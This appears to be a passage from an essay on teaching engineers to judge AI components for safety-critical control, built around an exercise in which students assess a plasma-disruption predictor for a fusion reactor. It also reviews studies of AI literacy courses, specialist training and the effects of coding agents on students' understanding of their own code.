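In a good answer, the students fix what they can before judging the network. They split the data by pulse, remove the shape signal, retrain the network and test it once on 100 held-out pulses, of which 20 are unstable. Suppose the network now gives a timely warning in 16 of the 20. The measured miss rate is 20 percent, and with 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as 40 percent. The requirement is at most 5 percent, so the network is not allowed to control the heating.

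The answer should also consider what happens when the network acts. Recorded pulses don't respond to commands, so even a perfect score on them would not show that reducing the heating helps. Reducing it might do harm. In the TCV ramp-down tests, one pulse lost its beam heating and developed an instability. Students should check that a separate protection system would still work if the network sent the worst possible heating command, and say whether a failure would threaten people or only the machine.

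Refusing outright would waste a network that may still be useful, so the students could allow it to run in shadow mode at up to 5 megawatts and state what would change their decision. To support the claim that its miss rate is below 5 percent, the network would need to go through 59 unstable pulses without a miss, or 93 with only one miss. At 100 unstable pulses a year, that would take about seven months or 11 months respectively, provided nobody retrained the network. The laboratory would also need a tested fallback and a restricted trial at low current. The network should report its uncertainty and recognise unfamiliar plasmas, as the National Academies committee wants learned components to do.

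Instructors should give more marks for the reasons than for the verdict. A student who refuses because neural networks are "black boxes" gives a reason that would also rule out a good network. Another student might find all six faults and then recommend "proceeding with caution", which leaves the control room without a decision. Some students should receive a sound predictor and a modest request, so that the class doesn't learn to refuse every time.

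*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends grading students on their analysis and their ability to apply it to a new problem, for example by giving them a planted defect or a change request later in the course. Here the examiner could tell students that technicians have replaced a magnetic coil and ask which evidence still holds. The requirement still holds, but the test results and the proof may not, and finding out requires comparing the new coil's readings with the old ones.

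### Measured learning, confidence and opinion

Much of the evidence on AI courses consists of opinions, and test results are less encouraging. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed trainees in a robotics programme. Their scores rose significantly on quizzes about each unit, but not on two versions of a general AI literacy test. The groups were small (the first had 13 trainees), so the study could have missed a modest gain. The trainees may also have learned the material without being able to apply it elsewhere, which would be a serious problem for people who have to judge an unfamiliar network.

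*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports gains mainly in the confidence of its roughly 27 participants, which is a poor substitute for a test. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) compared students' ratings of their own AI literacy with their answers to five factual questions and found a correlation of −0.39, so students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower. The result was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.21), and the correlation and *p*-value together imply a sample of only about a dozen students. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, but it gives no support for using self-ratings to measure skill.

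In *Preparing Today's Workforce for Tomorrow's Autonomous Transportation*, Ghodrat Abadi and Moghadam (2026) evaluate a seven-week certificate course on autonomous vehicles that they taught to 28 civil and 25 electrical engineering students, with five weeks online and two in the laboratory. They collected separate evidence from surveys of the students before and after the course, the students' ratings of it, and a review by industry experts. They report substantial gains in competence and confidence, and favourable opinions from both students and experts. Only the gain in competence is evidence of learning, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The report also appeared within months of the course, too early to know how the students would perform at work.

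A stronger study could use the flawed predictor. Researchers would randomly assign students to two courses and, some months later, give them all a new file with different faults. If half the students made the right decision after one course and 80 percent after the other, the study would need 39 students in each group to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The two fusion schools at MIT had about 45 students between them in 2026, so several institutions would have to take part.

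### Common training and specialist teams

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes a good case for specialist teams. It divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. Few people are strong in all five. Someone may know a standard by heart without understanding the machine well enough to recognise a new kind of failure. Some of these strengths also take years of seeing predictions succeed or fail. If every physicist took a short course in all five, many might learn the vocabulary without anyone in the laboratory being able to set a fallback.

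But specialists can't work on problems that nobody brings to them. The technician who replaces a coil doesn't need to understand neural networks, but has to know that a network uses the coil and whom to tell about the replacement. Someone who adds a logging program to the control computer has to know that it could make the network miss its deadlines. The best arrangement is probably a short course for everyone who works on the system and much deeper training for a few. The short course could be about as long as one SafeAV module and include a simple version of the exercise, done in mixed teams. *Beyond Models* (2026) describes a university course with a similar emphasis, whose semester-long project covers the whole system instead of an isolated model.

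Probability, control theory and plasma physics take years to learn, so a certificate course can't replace a degree for these subjects. The six master's modules of the SafeAV curriculum would take up only 5 percent of a two-year European master's degree, so a university could add them to an existing degree. Certificates are better for people who already have jobs, and for knowledge that goes out of date.

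Neither qualification shows that someone can work safely on a particular machine, so STFC requires staff to demonstrate this separately. STFC's five-year limit is too long for learned components, because a laboratory may retrain a network several times a year. Staff should repeat the relevant part of their training whenever the network's inputs, permitted range or fallback changes.

### When AI writes the code

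Coding agents can now do much of the programming in the exercise, and an AI system might find all six planted faults. Students still need to learn to find these faults, but for different reasons than a few years ago.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then extended their programs with only the chatbot's help. The agent's users did slightly better, but they did worse once the analysis adjusted for the better code they had started with. They still preferred the agent, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed their weaker understanding.

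The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model would write better code, but its users wouldn't necessarily read that code more carefully. Balepur and colleagues found the lowest understanding among students who pasted in the task and accepted the agent's edits automatically.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a programming task, while those without it scored 0.69. Immediately afterwards, only 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 percent of the others. This measure is only a rough guide, because recalling a line matters less for safety than knowing what the program must never do. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no effect of AI on how well people understood code, with average scores of 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4, but most participants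 scored near the maximum, so the study could have missed an effect on harder code.

Hazard analysis may suffer in a similar way. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI-written list of hazards will spend most of the time checking it and will find fewer of the hazards it left out. If an engineer working alone would find 70 percent of the hazards and an AI system would independently find 50 percent, together they would find 85 percent. But if reading the AI's list first means that the engineer finds only 40 percent of the hazards missing from it, the total falls to 70 percent, the same as the engineer would find alone.

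Siddique's account is a theory, and nobody has measured these percentages for a plasma controller. A field experiment he cites gives it some support. In that experiment, AI lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Better AI will miss fewer hazards, but the remedy takes little effort. Students should write their own list of hazards first, then ask the AI what they have missed.

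*Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) includes supervising AI-assisted work and validating its results among the skills engineers now need. Both require knowledge of the machine that may not be recorded. An AI system can check every recorded pulse, but it can't account for a coil that a technician replaced yesterday if nobody wrote it down. People also have to decide how much damage is acceptable and take responsibility for the decision to connect the network.

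Examinations can test whether students have these abilities without banning AI from their projects. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) describes a University of Sydney course on autonomous systems in which 87 students could use AI in their projects if they disclosed it, but not in the supervised final examination. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, offers some evidence for this combination from the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers. The patterns suggest that tests without AI admit people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. However, Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as fewer failed attempts, which could also come from real skill. For the flawed predictor, the question about the replaced coil would suit a supervised examination, after students had spent a week using any tools they liked.
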